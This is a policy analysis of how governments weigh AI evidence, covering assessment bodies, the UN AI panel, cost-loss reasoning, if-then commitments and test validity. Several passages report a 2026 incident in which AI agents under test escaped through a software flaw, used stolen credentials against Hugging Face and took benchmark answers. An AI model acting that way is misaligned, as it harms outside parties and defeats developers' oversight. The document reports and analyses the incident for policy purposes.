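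OTA's full assessments often took 18 months or more, and committees sometimes had to act before they arrived. After Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, they set out to cut Congress's own spending and ended OTA's funding, which was a little over $20 million a year. Critics said OTA's work came late and duplicated that of other agencies, and some conservatives still resented its studies of missile defence. The balanced board had made it difficult for one party to steer the studies, but it could not stop a majority from ending the office's funding.

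Part of the work has since moved to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO began with a trial assessment in 2002 and set up a dedicated team for science and technology in 2019. The team publishes long assessments, including several on AI, and two-page explainers for members with little time. GAO is safer from closure than OTA was, because Congress would find it hard to do without its auditor. But auditors mostly check what has already happened, and forecasting what AI will do in three years requires a different way of thinking.

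The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, took a more modest approach. Its board brings together members of both houses and outside scientists. It is best known for briefings of about four pages, which staff base on published research and interviews and send to outside experts for review. A briefing takes months rather than years to produce, and a busy member can read it before a debate. Four pages is enough to report that experts disagree about AI, but leaves little room to examine why.

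### A proposal for the NeurIPS conference

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, argues that none of these arrangements makes anyone responsible for finding out what the research community as a whole agrees on. In a 2025 position paper, *NeurIPS Should Lead Scientific Consensus on AI Policy*, he distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. Researchers and testers produce evidence, and efforts such as the International AI Safety Report have started to synthesise it. But a synthesis can describe 50 studies accurately and still leave a minister unsure whether most scientists would draw the same conclusion from them.

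Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, take on the job, starting with pilot projects that draw on the climate panel's experience. The conference already brings together university and company researchers every year and has long organised peer review. He expects two objections, that AI researchers disagree too much and that policy is none of the conference's business, and he rejects both. He has a good case on disagreement. Researchers who argue about whether AI threatens humanity may still agree that a particular benchmark no longer distinguishes between strong models, and officials could use a list of such narrower points.

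The conference's membership is a bigger difficulty. People who build and study AI models can judge whether a test score shows a real ability. But policy also depends on how a benefits agency will use the model and how a labour market will adjust, and they have no special knowledge of either. Many of them also work for the companies whose products are in question.

The UN panel, which began work after Bommasani's paper appeared, partly fills the gap because its mandate includes documenting scientific consensus and disagreement. But its 40 members cannot show how widely thousands of researchers hold a view. NeurIPS could measure that by polling the researchers.

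### Speed

The UN panel has weakened the common objection that a panel will always be out of date. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) recounts. The panel published its first thematic brief, on this incident, on 21 September. In November it published another on how countries can build their own AI capacity, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises.

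The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), appeared as an "advance unedited version" and soon drew criticism. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) ask why the panel picked this incident and object that it treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure to align the model's goals with human ones. The brief does give neglect of basic cybersecurity as the "default interpretation", but it describes the possibility that training leads agents to adopt goals of their own as the more serious concern. Experts differ on that ranking, and a slower process would have given critics the chance to contest it before publication.

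Less than three months is fast for a panel, but AISI reported on Mythos Preview within a week. A government that has to decide within days whether a model is safe to release needs a test rather than a panel. Panels suit questions that stay open for longer, such as how AI is affecting employment.

### Political appointment

Governments choose the members of the UN panel, and they argued about the appointments. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The United States objected to the panel itself, which its delegate called a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, so different members would probably not have satisfied Washington.

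The rules limit what a government gains by placing a friendly expert on the panel, because one member among 40 cannot dictate the text and no government can edit it afterwards. But governments still control whether the panel continues. The General Assembly can reconsider its terms at a review planned for 2027, and OTA's closure shows that an unfriendly majority can shut down a body whose methods are sound. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a fragile balance between governments' desire for assessments that fit political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political influence.

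Money also affects who can take part. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that members are unpaid, which makes it harder for scientists with few resources in poorer countries to contribute. The resolution encourages donors to cover travel for participants from developing countries, but travel funding doesn't give them the months that a well-funded professor can spend on drafting.

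### Vague compromise

Ressa said that when 40 scientists from different contexts negotiate a text, "you build toward the center", and the most contested findings need the most evidence to survive. She called the result the floor of the panel's concern, not the ceiling. A government that reads such a report as the experts' best estimate of the danger will therefore underestimate how worried many of them are.

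A compromise can also settle a dispute through the definitions it adopts. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's seemingly neutral definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that policies based on the report will repeat the omission. His evidence is mixed, because he also quotes the panel's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. But a regulator who relies only on the definition could miss that statement.

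Panels can reduce this problem by letting members write dissents. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed notes of dissenting opinions, and approval of the final report by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. Officials can learn from a page or two of dissent exactly which findings to treat with care. The proposal would also have let an advisory council revise the report's language, again by a two-thirds majority, to encourage political buy-in. That would have brought back the political editing that the UN panel was right to avoid.

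Careful wording can be lost once a report is public. The press release on the Hugging Face brief said that the panel was not predicting a severe loss of control, but also that the traditional model of safeguarding AI was "unravelling". The UN's own news story changed this to a warning that "current firewalls" were unravelling, although a firewall is a specific kind of network protection. The preliminary report recommends no policy, but at its launch Secretary-General António Guterres said its lesson for governments was "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

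## Waiting for firm evidence or acting before it arrives

A government can know how strong the evidence of a danger is and still be unsure whether to act on it. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from the most powerful AI models. He wrote that the state's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had also opposed the bill, citing a lack of scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. But the bill concerned harms that had not happened yet, so its supporters could not have produced such evidence without waiting for a disaster.

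Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* as examples of a growing demand for "evidence-based AI policy". They value evidence but argue that governments that require too much of it before acting will find it harder to get. Researchers on the other side think governments that act on guesses will restrict people without good reason.

### The case for evidence first

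On the evidence-first view, governments should base binding limits on AI on demonstrated abilities and harms, and until then should focus on finding out more. Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors made this case in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, arguing that policy should both follow scientific evidence and speed up its production. In an earlier article, 17 of them had written that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

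*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested in the month of his veto and Bommasani helped to write, uses a broad definition of evidence that includes simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past technologies, because people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. The report recommends that companies publish their safety practices and report harmful incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models. It also recommends that officials judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

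Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that restricting powerful AI while waiting for firmer evidence may not be safe. If only a few companies are allowed to build the most capable models, terrorists will find them harder to get, but so will the people defending hospitals and banks, and those companies will gain power that they can abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer measures that would help no matter which forecast proves right, such as early warning systems and more technical expertise in government.

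Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that research may yet show the risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They expect that a badly behaved AI system would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face partly supports this, because OpenAI's models misbehaved during a test rather than in a hospital or a power station. But the test still harmed an outside company. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models escaped through an unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials to take the answers to the benchmark they were being tested on.

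### The case for acting early

Casper and colleagues object that a high bar for evidence favours whoever controls the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes that other developers could have learned from. Lawyers commonly advise companies that an engineer's email about a danger may help the other side in court. A government that waits for documented risks therefore depends on records that companies have an incentive not to create.

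People who warn against waiting for firm evidence usually cite the tobacco industry. By the 1950s researchers had robust evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed it, but in public the companies called for more studies. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the first American regulation came in 1966 and required a single line on the packet, saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Casper and colleagues compare recent statements on AI with a 1965 statement by a doctor who testified against haste, and the wording is very similar.

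The comparison is limited because tobacco companies denied a danger that independent scientists had already measured, while the heads of several AI companies warn about dangers that nobody has measured well. In both cases, though, the companies know more than the public does. Casper and colleagues also point out that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors, including a vice-president of Meta. Readers deserved to know this, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

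In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers call waiting "woefully inadequate" for many risks because defences take so long to build. They add that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back by decades and that an AI disaster could provoke a similar backlash, which should concern people who want AI to advance quickly.

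### Where the two sides agree

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which govern what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because a duty to register models or report incidents is most useful when the government knows little.

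They list 15 such measures, including risk assessments by outsiders, plans for shutting a system down and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine and that the UK and the US had each adopted one, a government institute for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor endorse several of the same measures and also call them "evidence-seeking policies".

Legislators have moved in this direction too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that four measures recur in American state bills and foreign laws, including writing a safety framework and publishing it. California's second attempt at a law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). KQED (2025) reported that the bill would require the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report critical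 incidents within 15 days.

Registration is harder on start-ups than on large companies, which can more easily hire people to fill in forms, and the California report warns against rules that favour established firms. Casper and colleagues therefore understate the downside when they consider it practically negligible on the grounds that, at worst, some companies do unnecessary paperwork. But the burden is small enough that neither side has much reason to wait.

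They still disagree about what to do when disclosure is not enough. In June 2026 Anthropic, which had supported the state transparency laws, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing so fast that transparency alone was no longer enough. Officials who agree need a way to decide how much evidence to require before adopting a stronger measure.

### The cost-loss rule

The simplest method compares the cost of a measure with the loss it would prevent. Suppose that a measure costs C and would avoid a loss of L if a danger is real, and that the danger has a probability p of being real. A government that acts pays C whatever happens. A government that does nothing loses L with probability p, which is an average loss of p × L. Acting is the better choice when

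p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

Suppose a new model may be able to break into hospital computers. Securing them would cost $1 billion and, if the model has this ability, prevent $20 billion of damage. The threshold probability is 1/20, or 5%. The measure is worth its $1 billion cost at a probability of 10%, when it prevents an average of $2 billion of damage, but not at 2%, when it prevents an average of only $0.4 billion. L includes only the damage that the measure would prevent, so if attacks would do $50 billion of damage and better security would stop $20 billion of it, L is $20 billion.

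Under this rule, experts do not have to agree before a government acts. If one expert puts the probability at 8% and another at 60%, both should support the measure. Their disagreement affects the decision only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of 5%. A minister who insists on being 90% sure is applying the threshold for an $18 billion measure to one that costs $1 billion.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for catastrophic AI risks. An insurer can estimate the probability of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. A survey of machine learning researchers, cited in Fortune (2026), supports this objection. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human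 extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the numbers partly reflect how the questions were worded.

This is a serious problem for claims about extinction, but a much smaller one for the hospital case, where officials can draw on tests of the model and records of past attacks. A minister who refuses to estimate a probability still has to choose whether to act. Under this rule, doing nothing makes sense only if the danger is less likely than C / L, so a minister who does nothing is implicitly assuming that it is, without stating an estimate that other people could challenge.

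### When waiting brings information

The rule assumes that a government must make a final decision now, but often it can wait and learn more, as the astronomers did. Suppose that the probability is 10% and that a year of testing will show for certain whether the model can break into hospitals. A government that waits will spend the $1 billion only if the danger proves real, so its average cost is $0.1 billion. Acting now costs $1 billion, so waiting is better even though 10% is above the threshold.

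That result assumes that attackers don't strike during the year, before the tests finish. If they do, part of the $20 billion in damage can no longer be avoided. Waiting then costs, on average, 10% of the $1 billion plus 10% of whatever damage the delay allows. It remains cheaper than acting now as long as the delay allows less than 45% of the avoidable damage. That limit falls as the danger becomes more likely, reaching 5% at a probability of 50%.

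Acting now costs less if the government can undo the measure. Suppose that only $0.1 billion of the cost falls in the first year and that the government can cancel the rest if the tests find no danger. Acting now then costs $0.1 billion plus a 10% chance of paying the other $0.9 billion, for an expected total of $0.19 billion. Waiting is cheaper only if the delay allows less than 4.5% of the avoidable damage, a tenth of the earlier limit.

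| Average cost in billions of dollars, with a 10% probability of danger | Delay allows no damage | Delay allows 20% of the damage | Delay allows 50% of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Act now, with no way to undo it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Act now, and stop after a year if there is no danger | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Wait a year, and act if there is danger | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

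Real tests are less reliable than this one. If they missed one real danger in five, waiting would cost $0.48 billion even if the delay itself did no damage. That is still less than the cost of an irreversible measure, but more than twice the cost of a reversible one.

These figures support Casper and colleagues' distinction. A reporting duty costs little to start and a legislature can repeal it, so the government should not wait long for evidence. Such a law may still survive because nobody reviews it. A measure that closes down an industry needs much more evidence, because the companies and their staff may not come back. The first example also shows how much evidence can be worth, since perfect information saves the government $0.9 billion. A disclosure rule that produced it for $50 million would be a bargain even if it prevented no harm directly.

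Waiting is sometimes the choice that a government cannot undo. If a company releases an open model in the meantime, the government cannot recall it. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless recommend cautiously promoting open models because these models spread defensive tools and prevent a few firms from dominating. They concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control and ask governments to be ready to change course, but changing course would only stop later releases.

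### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule, set in advance, to take a given measure once a given capability appears. People who doubt that a dangerous capability will ever appear can accept a strict measure because they expect it never to apply, while those who think it is near get a measure that is ready in time. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, make this point about thresholds for automated AI research.

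The idea of pausing AI development when tests reveal dangerous abilities has had wide support among specialists. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal of this kind, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities. The word "sufficiently" leaves open the harder question of how dangerous an ability must be to require a pause, which a usable commitment has to settle.

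A policy of waiting for firm evidence needs a trigger that people on both sides would recognise. Google defined one for its Gemini models as the ability to help with major cyberattacks enough to cut their cost to a tenth or less. Because defences take time to prepare, Google also set an alert below that level, which Gemini 2.5 Pro reached in 2025. How far below the trigger an alert should be depends on the speed of progress. Fist and Khan's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* reports that AI's abilities in cybersecurity double about every five months. At that rate, they would double twice in the time it takes to prepare a ten-month safeguard, so the alert would have to come at a quarter of the dangerous level.

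A rule that takes effect when a model shows a certain capability also needs a test, with the tools, computing budget and number of attempts written down. If the rule applies when a model takes over a defended network in at least two of ten attempts, a model that succeeds one time in five on average would still fall below the threshold 38% of the time. The rule must also cover unclear results. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This approach places the burden of doubt on the developer, while waiting for a clear positive result would place it on everyone else.

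Finally, the commitment must specify what will be done, who will do it and how soon. A promise to "take appropriate steps" specifies none of these. Egan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, to be used if voluntary arrangements fail.

So far, most of these commitments are companies' promises about their own products, and a company can change its promise. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, described Anthropic's as a pledge to stop building models if their abilities outstripped its control over them. Anthropic later loosened the pledge, the institute notes in *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. A company also decides whether the conditions of its promise have been met. OpenAI has promised to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk in its safety policy.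 Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have reached that level, and that OpenAI did not confirm it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI may have acted well, but outsiders could not tell whether it was keeping its promise or making a separate decision.

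In November 2026 Anthropic applied a safety commitment before it had observed the AI-driven acceleration that the commitment addresses. Its safety policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI itself, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

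A trigger based on expectations gives more warning, which helps when safeguards take months to build. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because it relies on a company's judgement about its own future rather than a test they can repeat. In a filing for investors, a forecast of rapid progress also advertises the company. The forecast could still be accurate, and a company that misleads investors risks being sued. To use such a trigger in law, a government would still need to see the reasoning behind the forecast and say what evidence could prove it wrong.

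### The burden of proof

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome often depends on who has to prove what. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so a medicine stays off the market if the evidence is uncertain. If a government must instead show that a product is dangerous before restricting it, sales continue despite the uncertainty.

Anthropic has taken several positions on this question. In its 2024 comments on SB 1047, it preferred "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" (quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*). It wanted the law to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of telling them how to prevent hypothetical ones. By June 2026, it wanted Congress to require independent safety tests and let the government block or delay dangerous models. According to Quartz (2026), these rules would apply to large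 developers' models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The government would have to persuade a judge in Washington, DC, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the models and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

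Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and may make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The events of June 2026 support the second point, because the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models without first proving anything in court. But they also show why a company would want a judge involved, since a court can protect a developer from an official who acts on a rumour or a grudge.

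The word "imminent" is harder to defend. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of enabling an attack that does $20 billion of damage, and delaying its release until the flaw is fixed would cost $0.2 billion. Under the cost-loss rule, the government should delay the release because the chance of an attack is above 1%. A judge who read the bill as requiring that harm be likely and close would have to allow the release, but another might decide that a 10% chance of disaster is an imminent risk. The draft would leave a large policy choice to judges, and the government would have to argue its case with evidence that mostly belongs to the developer.

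The draft also seems narrower than Anthropic's June proposal, although a spokesperson told Politico that it represents the same ideas. The June proposal listed four kinds of catastrophic risk. The draft, as reported, covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. It omits AI that accelerates AI development, the risk for which Anthropic said in November that it had met its own threshold. Anthropic had also written in June that Congress should override state laws only if the federal regime were at least as strong as the company's own proposals. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after safety advocates protested, the company called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

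### The 2026 call to pace AI development

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people eventually signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried mainly that AI systems would soon design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them.

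The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one. According to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who signed the statement, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. The signatories turned to the government because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals.

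Others wanted action sooner. In September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to coordinate the pace of development. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they described this as "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe.

In their reply to the employees, Fist and Khan split the statement into three claims. The first is that companies are close to fully automating AI research. Fist and Khan found good evidence of rapid progress in software engineering. They found weaker evidence that models can choose worthwhile experiments, although in one project Anthropic's models improved performance on an open safety problem by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. They were unsure whether automation was speeding up AI progress overall, because Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration as of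 August. METR's November estimate has since strengthened the employees' case, at least for Anthropic.

The second claim is that automated research would be dangerous. Fist and Khan consider it plausible but hard to assess. They worry most about fields in which attackers gain more than defenders. A company can repair a software flaw within days, but protecting a population against an engineered virus takes longer. They also fear that a company whose models are far better than those available to the public could gain too much power.

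They say the third claim, that pacing is a good response, depends on how governments do it. They would first set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences and useful products. This is an if-then commitment, but the measure it triggers is unusual because the company keeps working and only changes what it works on. They fear that without such a plan, a frightened public would demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

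Until then they want only measures that would impose little burden if the danger proved small. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the American testing centre, more than eight times what Congress gave it in 2024. They would also make incident reports and risk management plans compulsory, but let companies decide how much to reveal about their progress in automating research. Casper and colleagues' argument about selective disclosure applies here, because judging whether a threshold has been crossed may require the information that companies would be free to withhold.

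They also want to extend the American lead over China so that the US has more time to manage the risks. That could defeat the purpose, because companies might have to speed up the same research to stay ahead. An agreement between the two countries would avoid the problem, but each would need to check what the other was doing with its chips without seeing its secrets. Fist and Khan report that the technology for this is immature and that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world are working on it.

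## Whether a test result supports the claim made from it

Every approach to AI policy depends on people reading test results correctly. Institutes report them, panels summarise them, and if-then commitments take effect because of them. But even a well-run test may not support the claim based on it.

### A method for checking claims

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University brief for policymakers (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the evidence links the two.

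The first step is to separate what testers can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities they have to infer, such as intelligence. Researchers call these abstract qualities constructs. The next step is to write the claim out in full, because "this model can be used as a calculator" is a much weaker claim than "this model is intelligent". Only then can an official compare the claim with the evidence. High marks in arithmetic support the first claim, but even excellent results on Mathematical Olympiad problems provide little support for the second.

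Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of a test score. Salaudeen and colleagues use five kinds of validity. The table applies them to the example of the company whose model answered 88 of 100 exam questions on housing benefit.

| Kind of validity | Question | How the company's claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | The exam has no questions about parents who share custody of a child |
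| Criterion | Do the scores agree with a measure that people already trust? | Models with higher exam scores make just as many errors when the agency's auditors check their decisions |
| Construct | Does the test measure the ability it is meant to measure? | The model finds the right answers by spotting badly written wrong ones |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | The model copes with typed forms from one office but not with handwritten ones from another |
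| Consequential | What happens when people interpret and use the score? | The agency drops its human checks because the average is high, and disabled claimants, whose files the model handles worst, lose money |

Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of 448 science questions that includes the GPQA Diamond subset. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of the questions correctly, so some developers have presented high scores as proof of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues find that a high score mostly supports a narrower claim, that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about specialised science in general needs more evidence, because GPQA leaves out medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. To support a claim about general reasoning, developers would also have to show, for example, that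 the scores correlate with success in real graduate exams or logical puzzles.

A claim that GPQA doesn't support may still be true, and other evidence may establish it. Salaudeen and colleagues describe their scoring as subjective and don't say how much evidence is enough, which depends on the decision. Under the cost-loss rule, a test that covers only some of a hacker's skills can justify a cheap precaution but would be a poor reason to ban a model.

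They recommend that governments require developers to state which claims their tests are meant to support, and why, before a system is used in a field such as healthcare. This would give most of the work to the people who know the tests best. It would not help with claims that governments make themselves.

### From AISI's estimate to a ministers' letter

In spring 2026 two British ministers used an AISI estimate of how quickly AI is getting better at hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. The estimate is based on AISI's capture-the-flag exercises and depends on how long a human expert would take to complete each one. AISI staff timed experts on over a third of the exercises and used experts' estimates for the rest.

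They then run each model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and calculate the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. This time horizon was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Finally, they fit an exponential curve to the best models' results over time. If the time horizon starts at H minutes and doubles every d months, it grows to H × 2^(t/d) minutes after t months.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before they answer. In a year, a time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the November rate and about 94 minutes at the February rate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions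 or the start of a faster trend.

The estimate is weakest for the longest tasks. Only six of the exercises take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few human timings for any of the six. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so AISI could not use the exercises to find the task length at which it would begin to fail. The evidence for the earlier trend is stronger. When AISI left out any one model, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and software tests by the evaluator METR imply 4.2 months. So AISI had good evidence that time horizons on tasks of this kind were doubling every few months.

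On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, sent an open letter to business leaders. The letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), said AISI had assessed that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every 8 months before. AISI had made its February estimate internally and did not explain the method publicly until May, so the letter's first readers could not look it up.

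The most important omission is the word "cyber". A careful reader could supply it, because the ministers had just been discussing cyber capabilities. But someone who quotes the sentence alone will apply it to medicine, translation and biological weapons, which AISI's exercises don't cover. METR's results extend the finding only to software engineering. The ministers also didn't say what was doubling, which was the length of the tasks a model can complete. A business leader might reasonably have understood that attacks would become twice as damaging every four months, but AISI hadn't measured how damaging attacks were.

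The ministers' figure also implies faster growth than AISI's published evidence supports. A doubling time of four months means eightfold growth in a year, compared with 5.9-fold at 4.7 months. The ministers may have seen a newer estimate that included Mythos Preview, since AISI calculates that METR's figure also falls to four months when that model is included. The comparison with "8 months previously" is also misleading because it suggests that progress sped up over the winter. The 4.7-month trend goes back to late 2024, well before AISI made its 8-month estimate, so some of the change came from AISI revising its view of a period that had already passed.

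The letter also leaves out some of the test's conditions, and one of these omissions makes it too mild. AISI had kept the token limit low so that it could compare models over time. It later found that the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens. If the same were true of the whole period, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months instead of 4.7. But the letter also omits AISI's warning that its results could not show how the models would do against defended systems, so it may have alarmed companies with good security more than it should have.

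AISI also wrote that its curve was not a prediction, but Kendall and Jarvis wrote that "the trajectory is clear" and asked businesses to plan for rapid growth over the next year. They were too confident about the trend, although businesses can sensibly prepare for growth that is only likely.

Their advice hardly depended on any of this. They asked company boards to discuss cyber risk, obtain a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as updates and backups, and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre. As they acknowledged, the government recommends the same measures against ordinary attacks. A company that lacked them in April 2026 needed them whether the doubling time was four months or eight. The advice relied only on the much weaker premise that attackers would soon need less skill, which AISI's test of Mythos Preview on a simulated company network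 directly supported.

The doubling time would matter if another official reused it. Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to take one year or three to replace hospital computers that no longer receive security updates. Over two years, the time horizon would grow 8-fold if it doubled every eight months, 34-fold if every 4.7 months and 64-fold if every four. The ministry would also need to know that AISI had tested hacking skills on undefended targets. Kendall and Jarvis could have protected such readers by writing more carefully, for example, "AISI estimates that the length of the hacking tasks that the best AI models can complete has doubled about every five months since late 2024, and the newest models are ahead of that trend."

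### How far China is behind the United States

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China partly to protect its lead in AI, so the size of that lead is a policy premise. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. NIST says CAISI must also assess the state of international AI competition.

Evaluators usually measure the American lead in months. They find the earliest American model that did as well as the Chinese one and count the months between them. In spring 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that Chinese model, released in June, as comparable to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 from February in cybersecurity. Britain's AISI also tested GLM-5.2, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open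 Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range of four to seven months.

Two later estimates come from outside government. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's cybersecurity index to assess GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and found that the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

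| Estimate | Chinese model | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

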